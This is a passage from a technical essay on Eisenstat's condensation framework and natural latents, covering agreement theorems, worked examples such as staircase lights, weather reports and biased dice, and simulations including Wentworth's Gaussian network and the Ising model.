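The same argument with the roles reversed shows that Z12 determines Y12, so the two shared latents are the same up to relabelling.

The private latents need not match in this way. Alice's latents Y12 and Y1 together determine X1, and X1 determines both of them, so the pair contains the same information as X1. Bob's pair, Z12 and Z1, does too. The two pairs therefore determine each other, but the proof does not show that Y1 and Z1 correspond on their own.

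The topic example shows that they may not. Alice and Bob both record the topic T as 0 for animals and 1 for tools. Alice's private note on a word records its position B in her list. Bob lists the animals in the same order but the tools in the opposite order, so his note records B xor T.

| Word | Topic T | Alice's note, B | Bob's note, B xor T |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| horse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
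| chisel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| saw | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's note has no mutual information with Bob's, although anyone who knows the topic can identify the word from either note. Both arrangements score perfectly for every set of questions. As with the two-digit display, the latents can be translated only as a set, and here the two arrangements differ just in their numbering convention.

Eisenstat's Theorem 5.15 extends this result to any number of given variables. If Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation, then for any scope A, Alice's latent with scope A and all her latents of wider scope together determine Bob's corresponding collection, and vice versa. A concept in this sense is a latent plus everything more general that one needs to interpret it, so "horse" would include the fact that horses are animals.

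The general proof repeats the two-variable argument. Suppose Bob has a latent with scope {1, 2, 3}. X1 determines it, so Alice's latents that bear on X1 must determine it as well. Her latents that bear on X2 also determine it. In her Bayes net, these two collections are independent given the latents they have in common, so the common latents, whose scopes contain both 1 and 2, must determine Bob's latent on their own. Applying the same argument to these common latents and the latents that bear on X3 shows that Alice's latents whose scope contains 1, 2 and 3 determine Bob's. Each further member of the scope requires one more repetition.

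The theorem applies only when both people condense the same given variables. The two-digit display from the opening example shows what happens otherwise. There, A is the first digit, B is the second and C records whether they differ. If the given variables are the two digits, A and B form a perfect condensation, and someone using A and C would have to fetch 2 bits to report the second digit, which contains only 1. If the given variables are the first digit and whether the two match, A and C are perfect and A and B are wasteful. Condensation can choose between the two ontologies without extra windows, but only after someone has chosen the given variables.

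A reader of *Condensation* found a small defect in its definitions. Eisenstat counts two sets of given variables as equivalent only if they are the same size. Adding a variable that never changes therefore produces a different model, even though it adds no information. The reader suggested banning such variables, though there may be a more elegant solution.

### Agreement with errors

Few real collections of questions will condense perfectly, so Theorem 6.8, the objectivity theorem, matters most for applications because it allows for errors. Its proof follows the same argument as the proof for perfect condensation, except that each step adds some uncertainty. The inequality for natural latents, H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ a + b + c, is enough to bound the uncertainty from one step.

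Let Z be one of Bob's latents. Choose some groups of given variables, C1, ..., Ck, each of which reveals Z fairly well. Let Y* be the collection of Alice's latents whose scopes include at least one member of every group. The bound then has the form

H(Z|Y*) ≤ H(Z|C1) + ... + H(Z|Ck) + m

where m is the total mutual information that Alice's Bayes net fails to explain as one brings in the groups one after another. If her latents fit the net exactly, m is zero.

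Choosing the groups involves a compromise. Suppose the given variables are thirty separate tosses of the coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, Bob's latent is the bias, and m is zero.

| Groups | Uncertainty about the bias after one group (bits) | Bound on uncertainty given Y* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 15 tosses | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 groups of 10 tosses | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 6 groups of 5 tosses | 0.24 | 1.4 |

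With two groups, the guarantee is very strong, but it only roughly locates the bias among Alice's latents. Y* includes any latent that bears on both halves of the data, even one that concerns only the first and last tosses. With three groups, every latent in Y* must bear on each third of the data, so the search is narrower, but the error is larger. With six groups, the bound is useless because it exceeds the 1 bit that the bias contains.

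Eisenstat explains in *Research directions in condensation* that one picks these groups to keep particular latents out of Y*. Including a group that lies entirely outside a latent's scope excludes that latent. This weakens the result only slightly if the group still reveals Z, and his stricter conditions for "almost perfect condensation" are designed to keep such losses small. Even under those conditions, two people's latents match one-to-one only if the latents have sufficiently different scopes. Otherwise, a small set of Alice's latents determines each of Bob's, and vice versa. Eisenstat thinks these looser relations may still show something interesting about how to understand the data.

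In the September talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for a theory of why people can learn language from each other and why different neural networks develop partly matching representations. The objectivity theorem is a candidate, but to use it as an explanation, one would have to show that the representations involved condense the same given variables well.

One reader of *Condensation* doubted that frameworks of this kind can achieve much for alignment. The reader argued that they tend to be so general that even their broadest theorems need questionable assumptions, which narrow the results in ways that are easy to misread. A more hopeful commenter in the same discussion argued that the theorem is some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that this happens under some conditions. The coin example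 supports both views. We can use the theorem to locate the bias in another mind's model, but the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on having enough tosses in each group.

### Three questions that cannot share notebooks

A staircase light with a switch on each floor has the same structure as the display with three windows, which had no perfect condensation. Let X1 and X2 be the positions of the two switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and let X3 = X1 xor X2 indicate whether the light is on.

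Theorem 5.10 implies that a latent shared by any two of these variables would have to be a function of each. Any two of the variables are independent, so the latent could only be a constant. Without shared latents, answering the full set of questions takes 3 bits, even though 2 would be enough.

Demski attributes such failures to negative interaction information, and the arithmetic of scores shows why. The two-variable equations fixed the size of the shared latent at I(X1;X2). With three variables, the corresponding calculation fixes the size of the latent shared by all of them:

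H(Y123) = H(X1) + H(X2) + H(X3) − H(X1,X2) − H(X1,X3) − H(X2,X3) + H(X1,X2,X3)

For the three words, this is 6 − 9 + 4 = 1, which is the topic bit. For the switches and the light, it is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1, but a notebook cannot contain a negative number of bits.

Allowing a small amount of waste doesn't solve the problem either. The size of Y123 can't be negative, so the total waste across the three single questions and the full set must be at least 1 bit, and the desk can only choose how to distribute it. Separate notebooks waste 1 bit when someone asks about everything. A single notebook containing both switch positions wastes 1 bit on each question asked alone. The desk can also tag the notebook for X1 with questions 1 and 3, and the notebook for X2 with questions 2 and 3. The clerk then works out the light from the switches, and the only waste is 1 bit when someone asks about the light alone.

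That last arrangement resembles how people ordinarily understand a staircase light, with the switches explaining the light. But the probabilities are symmetrical, so it would be equally good to store one switch and the light and have the clerk work out the other switch. If Alice chooses the first scheme and Bob the second, their scores are equally good overall, but their latents don't match one for one. People ordinarily treat the switches as basic because they know what happens when someone flips one, and the joint probabilities of the three variables don't include that information.

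### Free thinking and a fixed retrieval rule

Demski raises several problems with condensation as a model of thought. One is that the scores are in bits of entropy, and real notebooks can't always be that short. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, but a notebook that records a single toss still needs a whole bit. Ordinary compression avoids this by coding many tosses together, so that a hundred take about 47 bits. At the information desk, though, a guest who wanted one toss would then have to read the code for all hundred. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what guests usually ask, and perfect condensation avoids that kind of dependence. Demski isn't certain he has every detail of this right.

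He also objects that the theory doesn't count how much thinking the clerks do. In chess, for example, the rules determine whether White can force a win. The answer therefore has zero entropy, even though nobody knows it, and a perfect condensation uses no bits for it. Yet a real mind would find a notebook with the answer extremely useful. Many human concepts may exist partly because they save thinking, and a theory that counts only reading doesn't account for them.

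Demski also finds the retrieval rule artificial. Its two main assumptions are that guests may ask several questions at once and that the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The theorems rely on both assumptions, which he finds hard to justify except by the results they produce. A request for the capitals of France and Germany could just as well be one longer question. Instead of using tags, the clerk could choose which notebooks to fetch by following instructions in the one that comes with every request, and the fetched notebooks could contain further instructions.

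But this freedom would make the problem trivial. The desk could write a separate notebook for every possible request, and each guest would read only the bits in the answers. In the three-word example, the notebooks for the seven possible requests would contain 19 bits in total, and none would need to represent the topic as a separate concept. Demski suggests penalizing shelf space as well as reading. If only shelf space counted, the desk would compress everything into one file. He hopes that something between that and separate notebooks would yield a theory of abstraction somewhat like condensation.

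For the three words, the perfect condensation is best for both shelf space and reading. It takes 4 bits of shelf space, the least that can hold all the answers, and wastes no reading on any request. The staircase light requires a compromise between the two. Seven separate notebooks would waste no reading but take 11 bits of shelf space, while two notebooks for the switches take 2 bits and waste 1 bit whenever someone asks only about the light. Which is better depends on how heavily shelf space is weighted and how often people ask.

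## How natural latents and condensation translate into each other

A natural latent is a single quantity, while a condensation is an organized system of latents. Both theories require that a latent can be recovered from the observations it concerns, and that the latents explain how those observations are connected. In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), Gillen and Chiang prove theorems that make this resemblance precise. They extract natural latents from a condensation, build a condensation around a natural latent, and derive the agreement theorem for natural latents from the one for condensations.

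Their joint post mentions further results by Chiang, who writes on LessWrong as Daniel C. By mid-June 2026 he had not posted those results there, and nobody had commented on the joint post. Eisenstat lists the joint post as background reading in *Research directions in condensation* but doesn't discuss its theorems.

### Three weather reports

Suppose three towns each publish a daily report. Towns 1 and 2 lie in the same valley, and town 3 is over the hill. All three reports include whether a weather front is over the region (T). The two valley reports also include whether the valley is foggy (B). Each report adds one local fact (N1, N2 or N3), such as whether the town's market is open. The three reports are then X1 = (T, B, N1), X2 = (T, B, N2) and X3 = (T, N3). The five facts are independent yes-or-no bits with even odds.

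These reports have a perfect condensation. T has scope {1, 2, 3}, B has scope {1, 2}, and each local fact has only its own town in its scope. Someone who asks about towns 1 and 2 reads T, B, N1 and N2, which are exactly the 4 bits that the two reports together contain.

The three reports have no natural latent in the ordinary sense. Wentworth and Lorell's test for the exact case requires the reports to be independent given some value that each report determines. Apart from a constant, T is the only value that each report determines, but the valley reports are still dependent given T because they share information about the fog.

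Allowing small errors doesn't help. Suppose a latent Λ leaves *a* bits of the connection between the valley reports unexplained, and someone who has read only town 3's report is *c* bits short of knowing Λ. Either valley report reveals B, so the central theorem on natural latents limits the uncertainty about B, given Λ, to *a* bits. The reader of town 3's report is therefore at most *a* + *c* bits short of knowing B. But that report contains nothing about the fog, so its reader is 1 bit short, and *a* + *c* must be at least 1.

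Daniel C describes this kind of gap in his notes on natural latents. He compares the largest latent that is fully redundant with the smallest one that fully mediates. A natural latent exists when there is no gap between them. In this example, the largest redundant latent is T, with 1 bit, and the smallest mediator is T and B together, with 2 bits, so the gap is B, the fog bit. Between those sizes, a bigger latent explains more but is harder to recover from each report.

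### From a condensation to weak natural latents

Condensation handles the fog by giving it a narrower scope. To get back to a single latent, Gillen and Chiang start with a condensation that wastes at most ε bits on any request. They choose any set S of given variables and collect every latent that contributes to more than one member of S into Λ. This Λ is a natural latent over S in the weak sense, which requires only that the variables in S still determine Λ when any one of them is missing. Both of its errors are at most ε.

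For all three towns, Λ consists of T and B. Given T and B, the reports share no further information. Any two reports reveal both T and B, because at least one comes from the valley. Town 3's report reveals only T, so Λ fails the ordinary redundancy condition, which requires each report to reveal all of Λ on its own.

The general proof of mediation compares what someone reads with what the answers contain. A request for S brings out Λ, along with the latents that bear on only one member of S. For each variable Xi, those private latents must supply whatever Λ leaves open. Therefore

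H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi|Λ) ≤ score(S) ≤ H(X_S) + ε ≤ H(Λ) + H(X_S|Λ) + ε

Subtracting H(Λ) from both ends gives

Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X_S|Λ) ≤ ε

The left side is the mediation error for several variables. This is the number of bits that someone who knows Λ would waste by coding the variables as if they were unrelated.

To check redundancy, we drop any one variable from S. Every latent in Λ contributes to at least two variables in S, so it still contributes to at least one that remains, and a request for the remaining variables retrieves it. That request wastes at most ε bits, so the remaining variables leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latents it retrieves, including Λ.

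The converse of this result is false. The staircase light and its two switches have an exact weak natural latent over every subset. The latent is a constant for each pair and the complete state for all three. But the system has no perfect condensation.

### When the latent is natural in the ordinary sense

An ordinary natural latent must be recoverable from each variable alone. The obvious candidates in a condensation are Γ, the smaller collection of latents that contribute to every member of S. A request for any single member of S retrieves all of Γ, so that member leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Γ, and redundancy holds.

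But Γ may fail to mediate because it omits latents that only some members of S share. Gillen and Chiang require this lower-level structure to be nearly absent, meaning that someone who knows Γ has almost no uncertainty about the rest of Λ. If that uncertainty is δ bits and S has k members, the mediation error of Γ is at most ε + kδ. This bound is rather loose because it allows for up to δ extra bits in every variable, even though some of the omitted latents are unrelated to some of the variables.

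| Towns | Latents shared by at least two (Λ) | Latents shared by all (Γ) | Ordinary natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | T, B | T, B | T and B together |
| 1 and 3 | T | T | T |
| 2 and 3 | T | T | T |
| 1, 2 and 3 | T, B | T | none |

The last row would change if fog were rare enough. With fog on one day in a hundred, B would contain only 0.08 bits, and T would be a natural latent over all three reports with a mediation error of 0.08 bits, compared with the general bound of 0.24 bits.

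With only two variables, the condition on lower-level structure always holds, because any latent that contributes to more than one of them contributes to both. A perfect condensation therefore yields an exact natural latent for every pair of given variables, so a single pair without one rules out a perfect condensation. For example, two single tosses of a coin of unknown bias have no exact natural latent, so no set of given variables that includes both tosses has a perfect condensation.

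### From a natural latent to a condensation

To go the other way, Gillen and Chiang start with an ordinary natural latent Λ over all the given variables. They place it at the widest scope, keep a separate latent for each variable's own remainder, and leave every other scope empty. It is simplest to let the private latent for Xi be Xi itself, because the conditioned score then charges only H(Xi|Λ), the part that Λ leaves open. Someone who asks about S reads

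score(S) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi|Λ)

where the sum runs over the members of S. The number of bits wasted is H(Λ|X_S), the uncertainty that the answers leave about Λ, plus the mediation error over S. If each of these is at most ε, the waste is at most 2ε. This is why the error doubles.

The doubling is a worst case. Suppose we have two batches of five tosses of the coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and we put the bias at the top. The bias mediates exactly, so the only waste comes from imperfect redundancy. A request for one batch wastes 0.24 bits. A request for both wastes only 0.07 bits, because ten tosses reveal the bias better than five.

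Applying the same recipe to the weather reports shows what goes wrong without a natural latent. The table compares the condensation that stores T and B separately with two that have a single shared latent.

| Towns asked about | Bits in the answers | Only T shared | T and B shared by all | T shared by all, B by towns 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
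| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

If only T is shared, a reader who asks about both valley towns reads about the fog twice, and the wasted bit is the mediation error of T. If T and B are filed together, a reader who asks about town 3 reads about valley fog that is irrelevant to that town, and the wasted bit is the redundancy error of the pair.

A result by Daniel C simplifies the search for a good shared latent. Among latents that the observations determine and that have the same entropy, both kinds of error are smallest when Σ I(Xi;Λ), the sum of the latent's mutual information with each variable, is largest. This sum is 3 bits for T, which shares 1 bit with each of the three reports, and 2 bits for B. The same sum appears in the score for a full request, H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi) − Σ I(Xi;Λ), which for T is 1 + 8 − 3 = 6, as in the table.

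### One agreement theorem inside the other

Suppose Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent over the same variables. The central theorem on natural latents implies that each latent determines the other. Gillen and Chiang derive the same result from Eisenstat's Theorem 5.15. They place each latent at the top of its own condensation, using the construction above, and both condensations are perfect because the latents are exact. Theorem 5.15 matches latents only together with those of wider scope, but no scope is wider than the top one, so the two latents determine each other.

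The theorems that allow for errors also agree when there are two variables. In that case, the bound in Eisenstat's objectivity theorem reduces to the natural latent bound, a + b + c, so going through condensation does not weaken the bound.

When latents have several scopes, the guarantee for each individual latent is weaker. As with their private notes on animals and tools, Alice could file B under towns 1 and 2 while Bob files B xor T there, and both condensations would still be perfect. *Elementary condensation* calls this kind of agreement "cumulative".

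The theory of natural latents doesn't isolate the fog either. Over towns 1 and 2, the natural latent is T and B together, a single quantity with four possible values. This exactly matches the collection that Theorem 5.15 guarantees for that scope, because natural latents don't separate the two bits.

### What each theory gives up

The natural latent over towns 1 and 2 omits the markets and the fact that T reaches further than B. A researcher could recover the second fact by comparing the natural latents over different pairs, but the definition doesn't organise them into levels. Condensation does so from the start, and it also keeps the local facts. Its guarantee about those facts has little content, though, because everything at or above the scope of a single town amounts to that town's report, which Alice and Bob both had to begin with.

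The levels matter more if every pair of towns shares its own bit in addition to T. T is then no longer an ordinary natural latent over any two or three towns, because it doesn't account for the bit each pair shares. Any mediator between two towns must still determine T, but it may mix T with the bit those towns share. A perfect condensation stores T separately at the top level, where Bob's version must match Alice's exactly.

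Daniel C suggests that a mind would keep such concepts apart because different situations call for different pieces of information, and separate concepts let it use only what it needs. Condensation builds this into its score.

Condensation also requires more of the data. If someone added the staircase light and its two switches to the weather reports, the whole set would no longer have a perfect condensation. The natural latents over pairs of towns would be unaffected, because the conditions for each one involve only that pair's reports.

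Eisenstat's "almost perfect condensation" relaxes a different requirement. *Research directions in condensation* requires that there be few latents, that they come close to satisfying the Bayes net's independence conditions, and that any sufficiently large part of a latent's scope reveal it. This last condition lies between the two forms of redundancy, which require that the latent be recoverable from any one variable or from all but one. The bias behind thirty coin tosses satisfies it well, since any ten tosses nearly reveal the bias. But a request for one toss would waste 0.72 bits if it also retrieved the bias, so data can meet the relaxed conditions while scoring badly on small requests. Eisenstat says it is unclear how these conditions relate to compression and would like to unify the two.

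If only one of two such condensations has latents with well-separated scopes, Eisenstat expects each of its latents to correspond to a group of latents in the other. He illustrates how separation can fail with a picture of a tree. One latent describes the tree's position and rough shape, and narrower ones describe its branches. To distinguish the tree latent from a branch latent, one must be able to recover the tree latent from parts of the picture that omit the branch. This is possible if the branch is a twig, but a large branch is part of the tree's rough shape, so someone who can't see it doesn't know that shape.

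## Hand-built models and simulations: where the conditions hold and where they fail

The three weather reports condense perfectly because the example starts from five independent facts and gives each one to the right towns. Models like this are useful because researchers know how the data arose and can check whether a theory's latents match the structure they put in. A success proves that at least one system can satisfy the conditions and that they pick out a sensible concept there. It is not evidence that the physical world resembles the model. Failures are often more informative, since they can expose a condition that is too strict or a kind of structure that the theory misses.

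### A network of fifty thousand variables

Wentworth ran the earliest test in 2021, described in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. Finding a summary exactly requires working out which states of one region lead to the same predictions about another. For an arbitrary Bayes net, this is a type of counting problem that computer scientists consider even harder than NP-hard problems. Wentworth therefore used a network in which every variable is a weighted sum of a few others plus independent Gaussian noise, so that ordinary matrix calculations give the answer. He had in mind a solid object whose neighbouring pieces push and pull on each other while heat jostles them.

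He laid out 50,000 variables on a flat surface, joined neighbours in a mesh of triangles and gave each connection a random weight. He picked three distant patches of roughly 110 variables each and computed the covariance between every variable in one patch and every variable in another. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. Singular value decomposition splits the table of covariances into separate channels, each of which links one weighted sum of the first patch's variables to one weighted sum of the second's. Each channel has a strength, called its singular value, and the number of channels with nonzero strength is the number of quantities the summary needs.

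| Channel | Strength, patches 1 and 2 | Strength, patches 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 598,753 | 750 billion |
| 2 | 122 | 58.8 billion |
| 3 | 0.19 | 251 million |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 2,239 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 14.6 |

Wentworth treated values below about a hundred-millionth of the largest as probable rounding error. By that standard, each pair of patches needed about three numbers, and at most seven or eight. The two strongest channels out of patch 1 were nearly the same whichever patch was at the other end, with correlations of about 0.996. This is encouraging because the Telephone theorem allows the summary to differ for each destination.

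He also checked that he had not just rediscovered the patch's boundary. The variables on the boundary always separate a patch from the rest of the network, so listing them would be a correct but uninteresting summary. When he enlarged the patch, the boundary grew but the number of channels stayed the same.

The first series of strengths also appears in Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth's slides for a talk. The talk used billiards, electronics and a pencil as examples, but the numbers come from the random network.

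Information need not fall as steeply as strength, because covariance depends on the scale of the quantities and mutual information does not. If a quantity has a variance of 1,000,000 in each patch and a covariance of 600,000 between them, its correlation is 0.6 and the patches share 0.32 bits through it. If another quantity has a variance of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.19, its correlation is 0.95 and the patches share 1.68 bits. The second channel would be weaker by Wentworth's measure but carry about five times as much information.

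Rounding error also limits what we can conclude from the count. Between patches 1 and 3, the first channel is so strong that Wentworth's test can't distinguish the fourth from zero, even though the fourth has a strength of 2,239, far above that of the second channel between patches 1 and 2. The simulation shows that a few channels dominate, but not whether the weaker ones carry useful information.

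Other runs gave similar results, usually with summaries of two to five numbers, except when the patches overlapped or lay close together. Wentworth also tried networks without geometry, in which a few steps connect almost any two variables. Summaries in these networks needed ten or twelve numbers and were only sometimes the same for different destinations. He had expected worse results, but the comparison still supports his view that small summaries depend on distance.

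When the network's weights are small, noise destroys all the information before it reaches a distant patch, and when they are large, a single channel dominates the whole network. Wentworth set the weights at the boundary between these two cases, where he expected the most complicated behaviour, and argued that a network that abstracts well there should abstract well at any setting. This is reasonable for networks of this kind, but the argument can't cover systems that work differently.

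### What the simulation left out

The experiment tested only abstractability, the claim that small summaries exist. It involved no learners, so it couldn't test whether different minds find the same summaries. It also couldn't test whether the summaries match human concepts, because a network with random weights contains nothing like a tree or a bottle for a person to recognise.

The simulation in *Computing Natural Abstractions* also contained nothing that pursued a target. One reader pointed out that living things and machines adjust many variables together to keep others under control, an arrangement that random weights would rarely produce. This could matter because, for example, a thermostat keeps the indoor temperature steady in any weather, so indoor and outdoor temperatures hardly vary together, although each physically affects the other. Wentworth replied that an optimiser must make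 information about its target available wherever it acts, so the target is probably a natural abstraction, but he had not yet worked out the mathematics. The same reader asked about networks that repeat over time and about three-dimensional space. Wentworth expected three dimensions to cause no trouble, because the networks without geometry had done so well.

Wentworth next planned to approximate more complicated systems as linear within small regions. According to his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, this plan failed because of chaos. He wanted to find out what information survives in systems that amplify small errors, such as a gas in a box, but realised that he could not learn this from any small region.

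A linear approximation at a single point can miss whether a rule preserves or loses information about its starting number. For example, one rule doubles a number at every step, and another doubles it but keeps only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Both rules double small differences, except across the jump where the second discards a whole number, so the linear approximation is "multiply by two" in both cases. Under the first rule, someone who measures a late value can halve it repeatedly and recover the starting number very precisely. The second rule discards one binary digit of the starting number at every step, beginning with the most significant.

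Wentworth gave up on linear approximations and returned to theory, which led him to the Telephone theorem. When he wrote the update, he had not run the realistic simulations in his original plan. A reader thought this was too large a step, since many useful systems aren't chaotic and he could have studied linear systems with feedback first.

*Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) works out the best approximate natural latent for two observers who share many separate Gaussian components, some strongly correlated and others weakly. This latent explains just enough of each strong component to reduce the remaining correlation to a common level, the "waterline", which is determined by the permitted error. It leaves out components whose correlation is already below the waterline.

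If correlations weaken with distance, components should drop out of the shared concept one at a time. Suppose two components have correlations of 0.9 and 0.6, each falling by 10% with every step, and the waterline stays at 0.3. The weaker component drops out at the seventh step and the stronger one at the eleventh. Between those steps, the observers share a concept with one dimension instead of two. The essay's author acknowledges that the real world isn't jointly Gaussian, so this sudden loss of whole components is a prediction to test in non-Gaussian settings.

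### Thirty-six points in four clusters

Gillen and Chiang built a model to test whether condensation's score favours the structure that produced the data. The model generates 36 points on a plane, in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, and those in the same group lie fairly close together. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, which may be round or stretched along either diagonal.

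They compared three ways to describe the points. An autoregressive model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. A single-vector generator uses a neural network to turn one long list of random numbers into the whole picture. A hierarchical model has separate latents for the common shape, the centres of the groups, the centres of the clusters and the details of each point.

A simplified version with whole numbers of bits makes the differences easy to see. In it, each group's centre takes 8 bits, each cluster's position within its group takes 4, and each point's own details take 2. Each cluster has nine points, and any one of them is enough to work out exactly where the cluster and its group are. The table shows how many bits someone must read to answer a request.

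| Request | Bits in the answer | Autoregressive | Single vector | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 14 | 14 | 104 | 14 |
| Last point | 14 | 104 | 104 | 14 |
| The last point's whole cluster | 30 | 104 | 104 | 30 |
| All 36 points | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 |

All three models do equally well on the full picture, so ordinary compression doesn't favor any of them. The autoregressive model also does well when asked for only the first few points, but the last point depends on everything before it. The single-vector generator has to reproduce the whole picture to supply any part of it.

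In Gillen and Chiang's actual model, the hierarchical description still wastes some bits. A point lies near the centre of its cluster, so it shows only roughly where that centre is. The waste is worse for the shape, because one point reveals almost nothing about whether its cluster is round or stretched. If the three shapes are equally likely, a request for a single point wastes nearly all of the 1.58 bits that specify the shape. Requests for more points waste less, since several points from a cluster reveal both its centre and its shape.

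The score therefore ranks the right description well above two bad ones. But Gillen and Chiang already knew how the points arose and designed the hierarchical model to match. A harder test would be to give a program only the points and check whether searching for low scores leads it to the clusters.

### Almost perfect condensation

Even these tidy clusters fail to condense perfectly. Eisenstat's almost perfect condensation, which he set out in July 2026, is a weaker condition. It requires that there be few latents, that each be recoverable from any large enough part of its scope, and that collections of latents be nearly independent given the wider latents they have in common. Limiting the number of latents is a real restriction, since thirty given variables allow more than a billion scopes.

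Eisenstat's example uses a bag of biased dice. Someone draws several dice, rolls them in various combinations and reports only the totals. The totals are the given variables, and the latents are the biases of the dice and whatever is particular to each total.

In one example, someone draws ten dice from a bag that contains a few kinds and rolls every possible pair 100 times. The 45 pairs give 4,500 totals, which are the given variables. Each die contributes to 900 totals, and any two dice have only 100 in common. With ten biases and 4,500 private latents, there is barely more than one latent per given variable. The biases are independent because the dice were drawn independently.

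Recovering a die's bias can require totals from more than one pair. If die 1 favours sixes and die 2 favours ones, their 100 totals together may show that there is one die of each kind, but not which is which, because a total doesn't depend on the order of the dice. Die 1's totals with other dice can show which bias it has. If the condition requires 500 of die 1's 900 totals, they must include at least five partners, which is usually enough to make the bias clear. Two dice would be much harder to tell apart if they contributed to nearly the same totals, so Eisenstat's example has to avoid that too.

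These conditions are weaker than a good score on every request. If no request wastes more than ε bits, every latent can be recovered to within ε bits from any member of its scope, and the independence condition holds to within the same error. But the conditions can hold even when some requests score badly, as with the dice and the thirty coin tosses. They imply a good score only for requests large enough to determine every latent they retrieve.

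Eisenstat expects two people's latents to match one to one when the scopes in both condensations are well separated, and more loosely otherwise. He says that such theorems can be proved and outlines how error bounds follow from the objectivity theorem, but he has not published exact statements or full proofs. One-to-one matching may also need an extra condition to exclude superfluous latents. Otherwise Alice could add a latent that never changes, with a scope of its own, and it would meet all three conditions without matching any of Bob's latents. Eisenstat also admits that his definition is long and somewhat arbitrary, since it applies the same error limit to quantities that have little to do with each other.

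### Trees, walks and magnets

The dice satisfy the conditions largely because every total is about as informative as any other. In a picture, the location of a measurement matters. Someone who wants to know the outline of a lake learns more from the colours of fifty scattered points than from fifty points next to each other, but the definition depends only on the number of points. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a rule about coverage, for example that every point in the latent's scope must lie within a certain distance of a measured point. Two people with different rules could reach different latents, so he would like the choice of rule to be nearly unique as well.

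Eisenstat's example of a tree and its branches is still a problem, because the same threshold determines both how much of a latent's scope is enough to recover it and how different two scopes must be. Suppose any 700 of a tree's 1,000 points reveal its rough shape. A twig of 20 points is easy to separate from the tree, because 980 points remain without it. A limb of 400 points can't be separated, because only 600 remain. Raising the threshold makes recovery easier to guarantee, but makes more limbs inseparable from the tree. Eisenstat suspects that the colours in many natural scenes won't have an almost perfect condensation under either version of the definition.

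His random walk is easier to analyse. A walker starts at zero and moves one unit up or down at each step with equal probability. Alice condenses the record of a 1,000-step walk by noting the position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and so on, halving each interval. Given the position at step 500, the earlier positions are independent of the later ones, so her latents satisfy the independence condition exactly. Bob does the same but first splits the walk at step 400. His latents also satisfy the condition exactly, but his most general latent is the position at step 400, which is a different quantity from hers.

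Alice can still estimate the position at step 400. Without her notes, its standard deviation is 20 units. Her note for step 500 reduces this to 8.9. A note two levels further down, for step 375, reduces it to 4.5, and by the fifth level it is 2.2. She never needs more than two notes at once, because the nearest ones on either side of step 400 make the others irrelevant. So each of Bob's latents corresponds to a few of Alice's, and the accuracy depends on how far down her tree she reads. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best that anyone can prove about the walk. If it is, two minds could organise the same data equally well and still share no top-level concept.

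The Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, satisfies the conditions at some temperatures but poses problems at others. It is a grid of atoms that each point up or down, and neighbouring atoms have less energy when they point the same way. At low temperatures, nearly all the atoms line up. Any sizeable patch is then enough to tell which way most of them point, and given that direction, distant patches are almost independent. The majority direction is therefore a natural latent.

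*Conditional on Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* gives a rough argument that someone who knows the consensus can still reason about one patch without modelling the whole magnet. Without that knowledge, the probability of any pattern is a product of factors that each involve only two neighbouring atoms. Conditioning on the consensus could break this form, because the consensus depends on every atom. The essay argues that the form survives because knowing the consensus has nearly the same effect as applying a very weak magnetic field to each atom separately.

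Suppose there are a million atoms, and the number pointing up minus the number pointing down is about +900,000 or −900,000, give or take 1,000. A weak field can then make one consensus about 10²⁶ times as likely as the other, while changing the relative odds of patterns with the same consensus by only a few per cent. This works because the two possible values are much further apart than the variation around each. The essay presents this as a sketch rather than a proof, and notes that many systems, though not all, have such a gap between large and small scales.

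The gap closes near the critical temperature, above which the magnet no longer has a majority direction. Near this temperature, the grid contains large regions of atoms pointing the same way, with smaller islands pointing the other way inside them and still smaller islands inside those. In a flat grid at exactly the critical temperature, the correlation between two atoms halves only when the distance between them grows sixteenfold. No region size stands out as the natural place to separate the general from the particular.

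Physicists use methods called renormalisation to describe such magnets at successively coarser scales. A simple one divides the grid into three-by-three blocks of atoms and replaces each block with the direction most of its atoms point. If Bob places his blocks one column to the right of Alice's, each of his blocks shares six atoms with one of hers and three with another, so their coarse variables are related but not the same. Eisenstat would like to use the objectivity theorem to show how closely two such schemes must agree, but he has not solved this problem. It is a better test than the dice because physicists found these variables useful long before anyone proposed condensation.

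### Strings in place of probabilities

All of these models assume a known probability distribution. For a single photograph or text, condensation needs a version that uses strings of data as latents and programs as explanations. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat leaves this version for the next part of his survey. Gillen's notes, *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, give a simple version that he calls somewhat flawed.

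In Gillen's version, a main program reproduces all the observations using a list of other strings. To score a request, one deletes as many of these strings as possible while the program still gets the requested observations right, then adds up the lengths of what remains. Each observation includes its location so that the program can keep track of what it is producing when much of the list is missing.

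In a picture of two red squares on a black background, the main program can use one string for what red squares have in common and a separate string for the particulars of each square. A request for a whole square needs the main program and two of these strings, and little of their content is wasted. A request for one red pixel needs the same three, which is far more than it takes to specify a colour. Having a separate concept of a red square improves the score, but only through requests large enough to use it.

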